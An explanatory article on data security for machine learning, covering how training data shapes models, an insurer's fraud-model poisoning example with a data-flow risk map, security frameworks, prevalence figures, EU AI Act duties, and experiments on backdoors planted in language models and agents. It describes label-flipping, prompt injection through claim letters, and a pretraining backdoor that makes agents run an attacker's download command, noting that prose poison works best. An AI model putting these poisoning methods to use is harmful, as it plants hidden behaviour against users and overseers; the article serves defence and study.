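# Data security for machine learning: how weaknesses in data pipelines carry into model behaviour

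## How training data becomes model behaviour

Data security for machine learning means protecting the data a model learns from, and the data it reads while in use, against tampering, theft and loss. It overlaps with ordinary information security because this data sits in the same databases and passes through the same accounts and networks as an organisation's other data. But a breach has different effects, because a training program derives the model's rules from examples, whereas a programmer writes the rules in conventional software. A person who can change the examples can therefore change the rules without access to any code. A person who can only put questions to the finished model can sometimes recover examples from it.

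The first known attack on training data dates from 2006, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms by feeding it fabricated network traffic. Two years later, another group trained a spam filter on spam messages full of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to flag more legitimate mail as spam.

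### Training as repeated small corrections

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. An insurer's fraud model, for instance, takes the details of a claim and outputs the probability that it is fraudulent. Each training example pairs an input (a past claim) with a label (fraudulent or honest). A loss function turns the gap between the model's output and the label into a number, near zero for a good prediction and large for a bad one. Training searches for weights that make the average loss over all the examples small.

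The search proceeds in steps. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, draws a small random batch of examples, works out how the loss on that batch would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, write one step as

$$\theta_{new} = \theta_{old} - \eta \, \nabla_{\theta}\, \ell(X_B, Y_B, \theta_{old})$$

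where θ stands for all the weights together, X_B and Y_B for the inputs and labels in the batch, ℓ for the loss, ∇ for its gradient (the slope with respect to each weight), and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. In words: the new weights are the old weights minus a small multiple of the slope of the loss. The program repeats this for a fixed number of passes through the data, or until the loss stops falling. Inputs and labels are the only things from outside that enter the formula. Who supplied them, and with what purpose, does not.

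The same formula explains why every example has some influence. Suppose a step uses a single training example z, and consider its effect on the loss for some other case z′. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, show that for small steps

$$\ell(\theta_{old}, z') - \ell(\theta_{new}, z') \approx \eta \, \nabla \ell(\theta_{old}, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_{old}, z)$$

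The left side is the improvement on z′. The right side is the product of two gradients, which is positive when the two examples move the weights in similar directions and negative when they move them in opposite directions. Two claims from the same repair shop have much in common, so their gradients overlap, and the label on one shifts the prediction for the other. An example leaves the weights unchanged only when its gradient is zero, which roughly means that the model already predicts it perfectly.

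Garima and colleagues also prove that, if training takes one example at a time, the influences of all the training examples on z′ add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on z′ over the course of training. Whatever the model learns about a case therefore comes from particular examples. Real training uses batches, so credit can only be divided among examples approximately, but the approximation seems good. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the approximate and actual changes in loss per step had a correlation of 0.978.

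A single training record often has only a minute influence on a model, and influences of opposite sign can cancel. But Garima and colleagues point out that deleting one of several near-copies may change nothing even though the copies together matter a good deal. A defender who finds that removing one suspicious record makes no difference has therefore learned little about the effect of similar records.

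Training also does not by itself protect a model from wrong labels. In one test, Garima and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave 10% of the training images a plausible wrong label. The network matched 99.6% of the training labels, including the false ones, and its accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 87.0%.

### From pretraining to agents

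A fraud model may go through this process once, on one table of claims, but a language model goes through it several times, on different data each time. The first and largest stage, pretraining, uses mostly text from the web. The model learns to predict the next piece of text, so nobody has to write labels for the text. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model of 520 billion weights might need 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Developers scrape many sources because they need so much text, and no person reads more than a small fraction of it.

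Post-training is all the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. It includes fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with ideal answers. Organisations that don't pretrain models often fine-tune one that another company built. Post-training also uses preference data, which are records of which of two answers a person or a model judged better. Typically the developer trains a second model to predict these judgements, then adjusts the main model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

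*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) treats fine-tuning and preference training as separate stages because different people can corrupt them. The people who write and select the question-and-answer pairs can corrupt fine-tuning, while those who rank answers or build the scoring model can corrupt preference training.

Retrieval, unlike training, leaves the model's weights unchanged. When someone asks a question, the system looks up documents and adds them to the model's input, so the model can answer from a policy handbook or customer file it was not trained on. Editing a stored document can therefore change the model's answers the same day, without further training. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as running commands or changing records. The results of each action are added to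 the model's input. Vassilev and colleagues note that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, which makes prompt injection possible. A prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction.

### Data, model and orchestration

A system of this kind has three layers. The data layer consists of the sources, labels, datasets and stores that a model learns from or reads. The model layer consists of the training process, the trained weights and the files that hold them. The orchestration layer is the software that brings data to a model and acts on its output, including pipelines, retrieval, memory (notes an agent keeps between sessions) and tools. At the insurer, the claims database belongs to the data layer and the file of trained weights belongs to the model layer. The nightly job that retrains the model on new claims and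 the service that sends high-scoring claims to an investigator belong to the orchestration layer.

Published frameworks divide systems into layers differently, and "orchestration" has no settled meaning. Some authors use it only for pipelines and registries (catalogues from which teams fetch approved versions of a model). *AI Security Risk and Best Practices*, guidance from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and governance staff, uses the word in roughly this narrow sense, connecting it with the tooling that automates the building and release of models. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts retrieved documents, memory, tool outputs and the agent's loop of actions in a separate layer called "context assembly". Batzolis and colleagues have four layers (data, model, distribution and application) and put registries under distribution. A buyer who reads that a product secures "the orchestration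 layer" should ask whether that includes the documents and tools a running model uses.

Batzolis and colleagues write that a compromise anywhere in the data layer "propagates through every subsequent layer". They derived their scheme from earlier literature and measured nothing, so the claim is better read as describing what can happen than as showing that every bad record does damage. They add that manipulation can travel in the other direction, when data collected from users of the finished application returns to the training set. Attackers can also reach the data layer through the orchestration layer. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) cites research by IBM's X-Force security team in which attackers with valid credentials for widely used machine learning platforms, including Azure Machine Learning and Google Cloud Vertex AI, could poison training data and steal both data and models.

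### Poisoning, backdoors and three kinds of harm

Data poisoning is adding or altering data so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wishes. In the simplest version, label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, which can be a word, a pattern or a circumstance. In the first well-known demonstration, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the researchers chose. The classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch.

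An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the weights or the training code. But much poisoning involves no backdoor, because the attacker wants the model to give wrong answers on ordinary, unmarked inputs.

Researchers measure an attack's effectiveness by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. For a backdoor, the test inputs contain the trigger, and researchers should also report accuracy on clean inputs. An attacker usually wants a high success rate with clean accuracy unchanged. Neither figure measures how likely it is that someone could get poisoned data into the training set.

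The harm that follows is of three kinds:

- Integrity is lost when the model gives wrong outputs that serve the attacker, for example a low fraud score for a fraudulent claim.
- Confidentiality is lost when the system discloses what it should keep private, whether training records, weights or stored documents. One cause is memorisation, the storage in a model's weights of specific training examples that can be recovered from its output.
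- Availability is lost when people who depend on the system can no longer get timely and reliable service from it. Poison that makes a model wrong about nearly everything has this effect even if the servers never go down.

Vassilev and colleagues use the same division but call the second kind "privacy". For generative models, they add a fourth objective, getting round the restrictions an owner has placed on a model's use. They also point out that cryptographic methods can keep the data secret during training, but anyone who can query the trained model may still learn about that data.

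Poisoning that aims at availability usually shows up in standard performance figures because it lowers them all. Poisoning that aims at a few chosen cases is harder to see, and Vassilev and colleagues call it "notoriously challenging to defend against".

### Sixty claims from one repair shop

Suppose an insurer's fraud model was trained on 40 claims from one repair shop, 30 of them fraudulent. The model estimates the chance of fraud for a claim from this shop at 30/40, or 75%, and any estimate above 50% raises an alarm. Sixty more claims from the shop then enter the training data with the label "honest". This could happen without a break-in, for example if the insurer pays small claims without investigation and records them as honest by default.

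| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from the shop | 40 | 100 |
| With the label "fraudulent" | 30 | 30 |
| Estimated chance of fraud | 75% | 30% |
| Alarm at 50% | Yes | No |

The training update produces these percentages by itself. Suppose the model has one weight for this shop, which sets its estimate p, and uses the standard loss for probabilities. Each fraudulent claim then raises the weight in proportion to 1 − p, and each honest claim lowers it in proportion to p. The weight settles where these changes balance. With the original claims, 30(1 − p) = 10p, so p = 0.75. With the sixty added claims, 30(1 − p) = 70p, so p = 0.30. The attacker needs only 21 added claims to bring the estimate below 50%. A real fraud model would weigh many other features of a claim, so its estimate would probably fall by less.

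In a training set of 100,000 claims, the sixty make up 0.06%. Suppose the insurer tests the model on another 100,000 correctly labelled claims, including 40 from this shop in the original proportions. The clean model flags all 40 and is wrong about 10, while the poisoned model flags none and is wrong about 30. The 20 extra errors would lower an accuracy of 95.00% to 94.98%, a drop anyone would attribute to chance.

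The result is worse if the insurer draws its test claims from the poisoned data, as teams commonly do when they split one dataset into training and test sets. Of the shop's 100 claims in that data, 70 now have the label "honest". A model that never flags the shop matches 70 of the 100 labels and a model that always flags it matches 30, so the poisoned model scores higher on the test.

Jagielski and colleagues studied this kind of attack on real datasets under the name subpopulation poisoning. Their attacker could only add records and did not know the exact training data or the model's weights. Adding 126 images raised the error on one group of CIFAR-10 pictures to 74%, while accuracy outside the group stayed close to that of a clean model. On a dataset of faces, adding 29 images raised the error for one group by 50%. Each figure is for a single group, not an average over all the groups an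 attacker might pick, and the models were far smaller than today's language models.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, models that decide each case from nearby examples cannot avoid the weakness. The estimate for the repair shop is nearly as local as possible, because it depends only on the shop's own claims. Measuring accuracy separately for every shop, against labels the insurer trusts, would expose the change. But the attacker chooses which group to target, and the insurer would have to think of checking that same group, which next time could be a postcode or a make of car.

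*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) defines a vulnerability as a software or hardware flaw that an attacker can exploit, which is how most security teams use the word. It also lists poisoning among the vulnerabilities of data, where the definition fits awkwardly. The insurer's database accepted well-formed records, the training program lowered the loss as it should, and the alarm kept to its threshold, so there is no faulty code to patch. The insurer has to find the sixty records, correct or remove them, and retrain the model. Meanwhile, the shop's new claims score below the threshold and go uninvestigated. If the insurer records uninvestigated claims as honest, each one lowers the estimate a little further.

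## Mapping the data flows and ranking the risks

The sixty claims did their damage because a default in the payments process also wrote labels for the fraud model, and nobody at the insurer had connected the two. A map of the data flows shows such connections. It comes before any choice of controls, since a team can't protect a dataset it has forgotten or judge a permission whose effects it hasn't traced. Many organisations would struggle to start one. *Nearly two-thirds of companies have lost track of their data* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a survey by the security company Thales in which only 34% of organisations knew where all their data resides. Thales sells data protection and gains from a low number, but the problem will be familiar to most security teams.

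### The procedure

1. List every source, store, label queue, model and tool. A source is anywhere data comes from, including customers' forms, and a label queue is where people or programs attach labels to records. Include test datasets and models that other companies supply.
2. Record who can write to each item, meaning who can add, change, relabel or delete anything in it. Count program accounts as well as people, and outsiders whose input gets in without review.
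3. Follow each write forward. Draw an arrow from every item to whatever reads it, and keep following arrows until they end at a decision or an action. Everything on the way is the reach of that write.
4. Note how soon somebody would see a harmful change, and name the check that would show it. If nobody can name one, write "no check".
5. Note whether anyone could undo the change. Restoring a file may take minutes. Retraining a model takes longer, because someone first has to find the bad records, and a payment may be gone for good.

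Some arrows form a loop, like the one from the insurer's fraud scores to its labels and back to the fraud model. Loops are worth marking separately on the map, because an error inside one can grow even if the attacker does nothing more. A second list, of who can read each item, shows where data could leak. The ranking below covers only tampering.

### The insurer's eight flows

The insurer runs three systems. Its fraud classifier retrains every night on the claims database, using labels from claims staff and from the rule that records small, uninvestigated claims as honest. An assistant answers staff questions using policies and procedures retrieved from a document store. An agent reads new claims with their attachments (invoices, photographs, letters), fills in missing fields and releases payments below a set limit. Both the assistant and the agent run on a language model from an outside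 supplier.

Each flow gets a score from 1 to 3 on four counts, with 3 the worst:

- Write access scores 3 if outsiders can write without review, 2 if many staff or a supplier can, and 1 if only a few named people or accounts can.
- Reach scores 3 if the write can lead to an action that no person approves, 2 if it changes a model's decisions across many cases, and 1 if it changes an answer that someone reads before acting.
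- Detection scores 3 if no current check would show the change, 2 if one would within about a month, and 1 if one would within a day.
- Reversal scores 3 if the effects leave the company, 2 if someone must find bad records and retrain, and 1 if an earlier version solves the problem.

| Flow | Who can write | What the write reaches | When a change would show | How to undo it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
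| Claim attachments, read by the agent | Any claimant (3) | Claim records and small payments (3) | Monthly reconciliation of payments (2) | Money may be gone (3) | 11 |
| The agent's entries in claim records, read by the fraud classifier | The agent's account, and through it any claimant (3) | Fraud scores (2) | No check (3) | Find false entries, retrain (2) | 10 |
| Small claims recorded as honest by default | Any claimant or repair shop (3) | Fraud scores (2) | No check (3) | Find false labels, retrain (2) | 10 |
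| The supplied language model | The supplier (2) | Assistant and agent (3) | No check (3) | Return to the earlier version (1) | 9 |
| Staff labels on investigated claims | All claims staff (2) | Fraud scores (2) | Monthly recheck of a sample (2) | Find false labels, retrain (2) | 8 |
| Test claims for the fraud classifier | Two data scientists (1) | Which version goes live (2) | No check (3) | Restore a saved copy (1) | 7 |
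| Document store, read by the assistant | Most staff (2) | Answers that staff read (1) | When a reader notices, perhaps within weeks (2) | Restore a saved copy (1) | 6 |
| The classifier's file of weights | One deployment account (1) | Fraud scores (2) | Daily comparison with the approved version (1) | Restore a saved copy (1) | 5 |

The totals only rank the flows, so scoring 10 points does not mean a flow is twice as dangerous as one with 5. An insurer with different checks would get a different ranking.

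The second row is scored on the basis that when a model writes the data, everyone who can influence its input has write access too. The agent fills in the fields from what it reads, and any claimant can supply something for it to read. If a letter contains a prompt injection that the agent follows, the false entry goes into the claims database and the classifier trains on it that night. The row may look wrong to an auditor because the company's list of permissions shows a single account with write access to those fields, which would earn a 1 and bring the total down to 8.

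The weights file ranks last because of controls the insurer already has, although many teams would guard it first and anyone who replaces it controls every fraud score. Without the daily comparison and the saved copies, its total would rise to 8, the same as staff labels. The score applies only to a file that the insurer produced itself. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), an intelligence and cyber security agency, warns that a packaged model from a public platform can carry malicious code that runs when someone loads it. Such code could affect far more than fraud scores.

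A map also goes out of date. If the insurer lets the agent consult the document store for payment rules, a write to the store can now lead to a payment, so both reach and reversal go from 1 to 3. The store's total rises from 6 to 10, even though its contents and permissions haven't changed.

### What the published frameworks cover

Several frameworks include ready-made lists that save time on the first step, but these are general and can't show how data moves between an organisation's systems.

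The US National Security Agency published guidance on AI data security in May 2025, jointly with other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance (NSA, 2025) divides the AI lifecycle into six stages, taken from an earlier NIST framework: plan and design, collect and process data, build and use the model, verify and validate, deploy and use, and operate and monitor. A table lists security tasks and up to three risks for each stage. Supply-chain risk applies at every stage, maliciously modified data from the second stage onwards, and data drift (change over time in the inputs a working system receives) in the last two.

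The table is useful for scheduling work. The agencies tell operators to verify and validate again whenever new data or user feedback enters the model, which for the insurer's classifier means every night. But no stage deals specifically with retrieval or tools, so the insurer's top-ranked flow would be covered only under "deploy and use". The agencies also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. This rule could miss a slow attack, since sixty claims spread over a year would look like drift.

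The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance of October 2025 is a better starting point for the inventory. It divides the supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services, and gives a key question for each risk, such as how an organisation knows that nobody has tampered with its training data. Agencies from seven other countries co-signed the revised edition of March 2026, which added advice to quarantine and test outside data before it enters internal systems. The guidance also tells organisations to require and maintain an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in a system. The Atlantic Council (2025), a US think tank, similarly argues that protection should extend to every data component in the supply chain, with a "Know Your Supplier" approach to each. A supply-chain view works better for things a company buys or downloads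 than for data it creates by accident, such as the insurer's default labels. For language models and agents, the Australian guidance mostly refers readers to other sources.

The other three frameworks catalogue attacks. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives each type of attack a code, which helps teams confirm they mean the same thing. The Australian guidance uses five of these codes for poisoning, because the taxonomy separates attacks by aim and method. Low-quality or biased data has no code, since nobody intends it as an attack. The insurer's sixty labels would therefore have a code only if the repair shop planned them, though the same labels produced by carelessness would affect the model identically.

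MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base from the US non-profit MITRE, describes attacks stage by stage. Foundjem and colleagues list its tactics, from reconnaissance and initial access through persistence to exfiltration and impact. ATLAS is useful for planning a rehearsal with an attacking team, but less useful for analysing fraud by a repair shop that submits false claims through the normal form, because the shop needs hardly any of those steps. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, from a non-profit known for its lists of web security flaws, covers risks in assistants and agents that ATLAS users might neglect. Its 2025 edition includes prompt injection, poisoning, weaknesses in retrieval stores and "excessive agency" (giving a model more power to act than its job requires). The list was not meant for a fraud classifier that contains no language model.

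Foundjem and colleagues tried to combine such catalogues in one map that links threats to stages of development and to five layers of assets: data, software, storage, system and network. Of its 93 threats, 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports about AI failures) and 55 from research papers. They also examined 854 repositories of machine learning code. The most common weaknesses were denial of service, poor input checking and buffer overflows, which are all familiar from ordinary software and which a team would miss if it looked only for attacks specific to machine learning.

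A language model, ChatGPT-4o, extracted the attack methods, vulnerabilities and stages from more than 300 articles, so individual links on the map need checking against the original articles. The paper wrongly lists GPT-2 among convolutional neural networks, and its abstract and introduction differ on which stages attackers target most. The counts also reflect what people have published, since 59% of the threats come from the literature, where researchers favour new attacks.

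One of their tables sorts attackers into four types by access. It could mislead anyone who used it for step 2, because it treats the weakest type, which has only the public interface, as able to reach only the running service. But at the insurer, a claimant with only the claim form can alter training data.

### How often poisoning happens

The insurer's table has no column for likelihood, because no reliable figure exists. One figure that circulates appeared in the first edition of guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), which wrote that "around 25% of organisations" had been victims of AI data poisoning and credited this to unnamed research from 2025. The March 2026 edition has "several organisations" instead. The agencies don't mention the change in their summary of the revision, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They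 also removed two other survey percentages in that edition, so they may simply have decided against quoting such figures.

The likely origin is a survey for IO, a company that sells compliance software. In September 2025, a month before the guidance appeared, IO (2025) announced that one in four organisations (26%) had fallen victim to data poisoning in the past year. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 3,001 information security managers, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US, between 23 July and 7 August.

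The figure rests on what managers reported about their own organisations, and IO's account of the method mentions no evidence that any dataset was poisoned. Other answers in the survey make the figure harder to believe. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025), which presents the results, shows poisoning as more common than ransomware (19%) and nearly as common as phishing (30%). Ransomware victims receive a demand for money, whereas poisoning is hard to notice even for specialists who look for it. In the same survey, 71% of organisations reported being fined in the past year for a data breach or a violation of data protection rules. If the UK respondents answered like the rest, about 1,400 of their organisations would have been fined, but the UK regulator normally publishes a few dozen fines a year at most. Some respondents may have misunderstood the questions, or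 counted any bad data in an AI system as poisoning.

Official statistics give a rough check on IO's figure. The *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* (2025), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, found that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack of any kind in the previous twelve months. IO's rate for poisoning alone is three-fifths of that. The comparison doesn't refute IO's figure, because companies with an information security manager are probably larger than the average business and more attractive targets. Many organisations may also not know whether their data has been poisoned. ISACA found that a third of European organisations couldn't say whether an AI-powered cyberattack had hit them. Poisoning is a different kind of attack, but a silent change to a training set is unlikely to be easier to spot.

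Documented cases are few. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, presents four as prominent real-world examples:

- In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly changed its behaviour through what they wrote to it. Of the four, this is the clearest case of outsiders altering a working system.
- Work from 2023 on Wikipedia and LAION, a large collection of links to captioned images, concerned how attackers could poison web datasets cheaply. Researchers did it to expose the weakness.
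- The Russian-linked Pravda network has placed manipulated material in open sources, including editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz writes that the material may later enter training data or turn up through retrieval, which falls short of a measured effect on a particular model.
- The warfarin case, on a model for dosing a blood-thinning drug, was a research study.

The Australian guidance also states that joint reporting "confirmed" attackers are already poisoning training data. The joint reporting appears to be the NSA guidance, which makes the claim in general terms and cites the 2023 research to support its discussion of web data.

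Taken literally, IO's result would mean about 780 victims in its sample alone. Victims have good reasons to keep quiet, and some never find out. The public record therefore surely understates the problem, but it gives no support for a rate anywhere near 25%. A risk calculation that uses IO's figure will look more precise than it is, and a vendor who quotes the figure should be able to explain where it came from.

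### Duties under the EU AI Act

For some systems, the law requires part of this work regardless of how likely an attack is. The EU AI Act's strictest data duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses in areas such as employment, credit and insurance, as well as safety components of regulated products. Organisations in ISACA's survey cited the Act more often than any other governance framework (45%, against 26% for NIST), while 26% followed no framework.

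Article 10 covers the datasets used for training, validation and testing. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must have suitable practices for managing them. These include how it collects, labels and cleans the data, where the data came from, what assumptions it makes, and how it checks for biases and gaps. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Documents that an assistant looks up while in use don't clearly belong to any of the three kinds of dataset.

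Article 15(5) requires a high-risk system to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article prescribes no particular technique or test. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" leaves some doubt about whether the article covers a claims handler who misuses a legitimate account, though the list of attacks is not limited to third parties.

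Neither article is binding yet. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The insurer's fraud classifier probably falls outside these duties. The insurance entry in the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, and the entry on creditworthiness expressly excludes the detection of financial fraud. A model that priced health cover would be on the list, so if the insurer trained one on the same claims database, Article 10 would apply to the agent's entries and the default labels in its training data, and the insurer would have to account for where they came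 from.

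## How much bad data it takes to change a model

The repair shop needed only 21 false labels to silence the alarm, no matter how many claims from other shops the insurer held. Experiments on language models have shown a similar result on a far larger scale. For some backdoors, whether the attack works depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Other factors also matter, including the stage of training at which the poisoned documents are added, the training that follows and the clean data around them, but the evidence on these is newer and partly contradictory.

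### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers used to describe poisoning mostly as a percentage of training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of a model's pretraining text. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, models would become harder to poison as they grew.

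Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, making eight set-ups. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions and ran every combination three times.

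The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger and to write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

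The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of each training set gives their share:

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

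The share fell by a factor of more than 20 and the attack worked about equally well.

The influence formula of Garima and colleagues suggests one reason dilution gave so little protection. A clean news story or recipe doesn't contain the trigger, so its gradient should overlap little with that of a triggered input, and training on it should hardly change what the model writes after the trigger. Even a billion such documents should therefore do little to counteract the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may also offset any dilution that does occur, because they learn from fewer examples.

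The researchers also tested whether the result held for attacks that don't make a model produce gibberish. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a copy saved halfway through, and added poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share varied from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack had similar success rates in runs that used the same number of poisoned examples. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each of them less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and each batch produces only one update, no matter how many poisoned examples it contains.

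Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, again with the language-switching backdoor. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Curves fitted to these results imply that the number needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so slowly that a hundredfold increase makes little difference. The researchers acknowledge that many other formulas would fit the same points. But the numbers are small enough to matter to an organisation that pays contractors to write fine-tuning examples, since one person could write 90 in a few days.

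The number of bad examples needed also depends on training settings. When the researchers raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo sixteenfold, that number fell from 90 to 20. This makes sense because the update formula multiplies the effect of every example, good or bad, by the learning rate. A lower rate offers some protection, but the model also learns more slowly from the examples the organisation wants it to follow.

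### Limits of the 250-document result

The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from an attack with an unusually simple aim, making the model produce gibberish. This requires no judgement from the model, and neither does changing language. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour, such as a harmful action taken only in certain situations, would need more poisoned data. The threshold for their own attack lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, a range they did not narrow further. The threshold also does not apply to every attack. The strength of at least one attack published in 2026 varied with the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned documents.

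The experiments were also limited in model size. The largest model had 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens. A very large model might train on 11 trillion tokens, as estimated earlier, and 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of that training set. The trend in the table gives reason to worry about models of that size, but no one has tested the attack on one.

The researchers also measured most of their attacks straight after poisoning, when a backdoor is strongest. When they trained Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly faded. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they drew no general rule because they had compared only three mixtures. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with all the poison at the beginning. Training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's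 success rate close to zero.

The researchers also trained against the planted behaviour itself. They trained two poisoned versions of GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and similar training cut it almost to zero in Pythia. The test favoured the defender because the researchers knew that the backdoor involved German. A real developer wouldn't know what to train against, but the researchers don't claim that the attack would succeed against a realistic post-training process.

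### A backdoor that reaches an agent

The earlier experiments left open whether poison in pretraining data alone could make a finished agent run an attacker's command, even if all the later training was clean. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up this question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The poison linked a trigger to a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server. Each model then went through three clean stages of post-training:

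- Fine-tuning on general instructions and command-line tasks taught it to act as an agent.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts a model directly on preference data without a separate scoring model, taught it to prefer safe answers.
- Reinforcement learning then gave it command-line tasks whose results a program could check, and strengthened whatever had led to correct results.

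The researchers compared two types of trigger. One was a string that never occurs in normal text, so an attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent would read. The other was file paths containing a particular company's name, which could appear without the attacker placing them there. They tested each model on about 1,000 requests, with 32 attempts at each, and counted an attempt as successful if the output contained the attacker's command.

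| Trigger | Weights in the model | Requests with at least one success in 32 attempts | Success rate of a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

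The figures are averages over three training runs, which sometimes differed substantially. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the rate within 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Allowing 32 attempts flatters the attacker because a single success among them counts the same as 32. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success would be

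$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

so a success rate of 10% per attempt would turn into 97%. At the 1.8% measured for the rare string in the largest model, the formula gives 44%, far above the 10.5% that the researchers found. The successes must therefore have clustered on certain requests and in certain training runs, while most requests never produced the command at all.

Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters a trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for a company that wants to know whether any of its machines could be compromised. But trying one request 32 times is different from handling 32 different requests in a working month. To estimate its exposure, a company would do better to start from the single-attempt rate and its own guess at how often the trigger would appear. Even the single-attempt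 rate is high for the ordinary trigger in the largest model, at about half.

The gap between the two triggers in the table is hard to interpret because the researchers tested them on different kinds of request. The requests with the ordinary trigger asked for help setting up systems, where downloading and running a script is plausible. The researchers excluded such requests when testing the rare string, and they also used other kinds of task when testing poisoned models without a trigger. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 92.7% came from the file path and how much from the type of request. It does show that the poison was the cause, because models without poisoned pretraining didn't produce the command on any prompt.

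On control prompts without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%, so an ordinary acceptance test would not have detected the poisoning.

Poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command in plain prose worked much better than imitation conversations in which an assistant carried out the command. For the ordinary trigger in the largest model, the conversations reached a success rate of only 3.2% within 32 attempts. The researchers suggest that the model learns the prose as a fact about the world, and that later conversational training doesn't correct it. A filter that removes suspicious chat transcripts would miss the prose documents, which are more dangerous.

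### Count and share in the agent experiments

The main experiment poisoned 0.1% of the data, or roughly 500,000 short documents going by the researchers' figures for their smaller doses. That is 2,000 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed, and about 240 times as many tokens.

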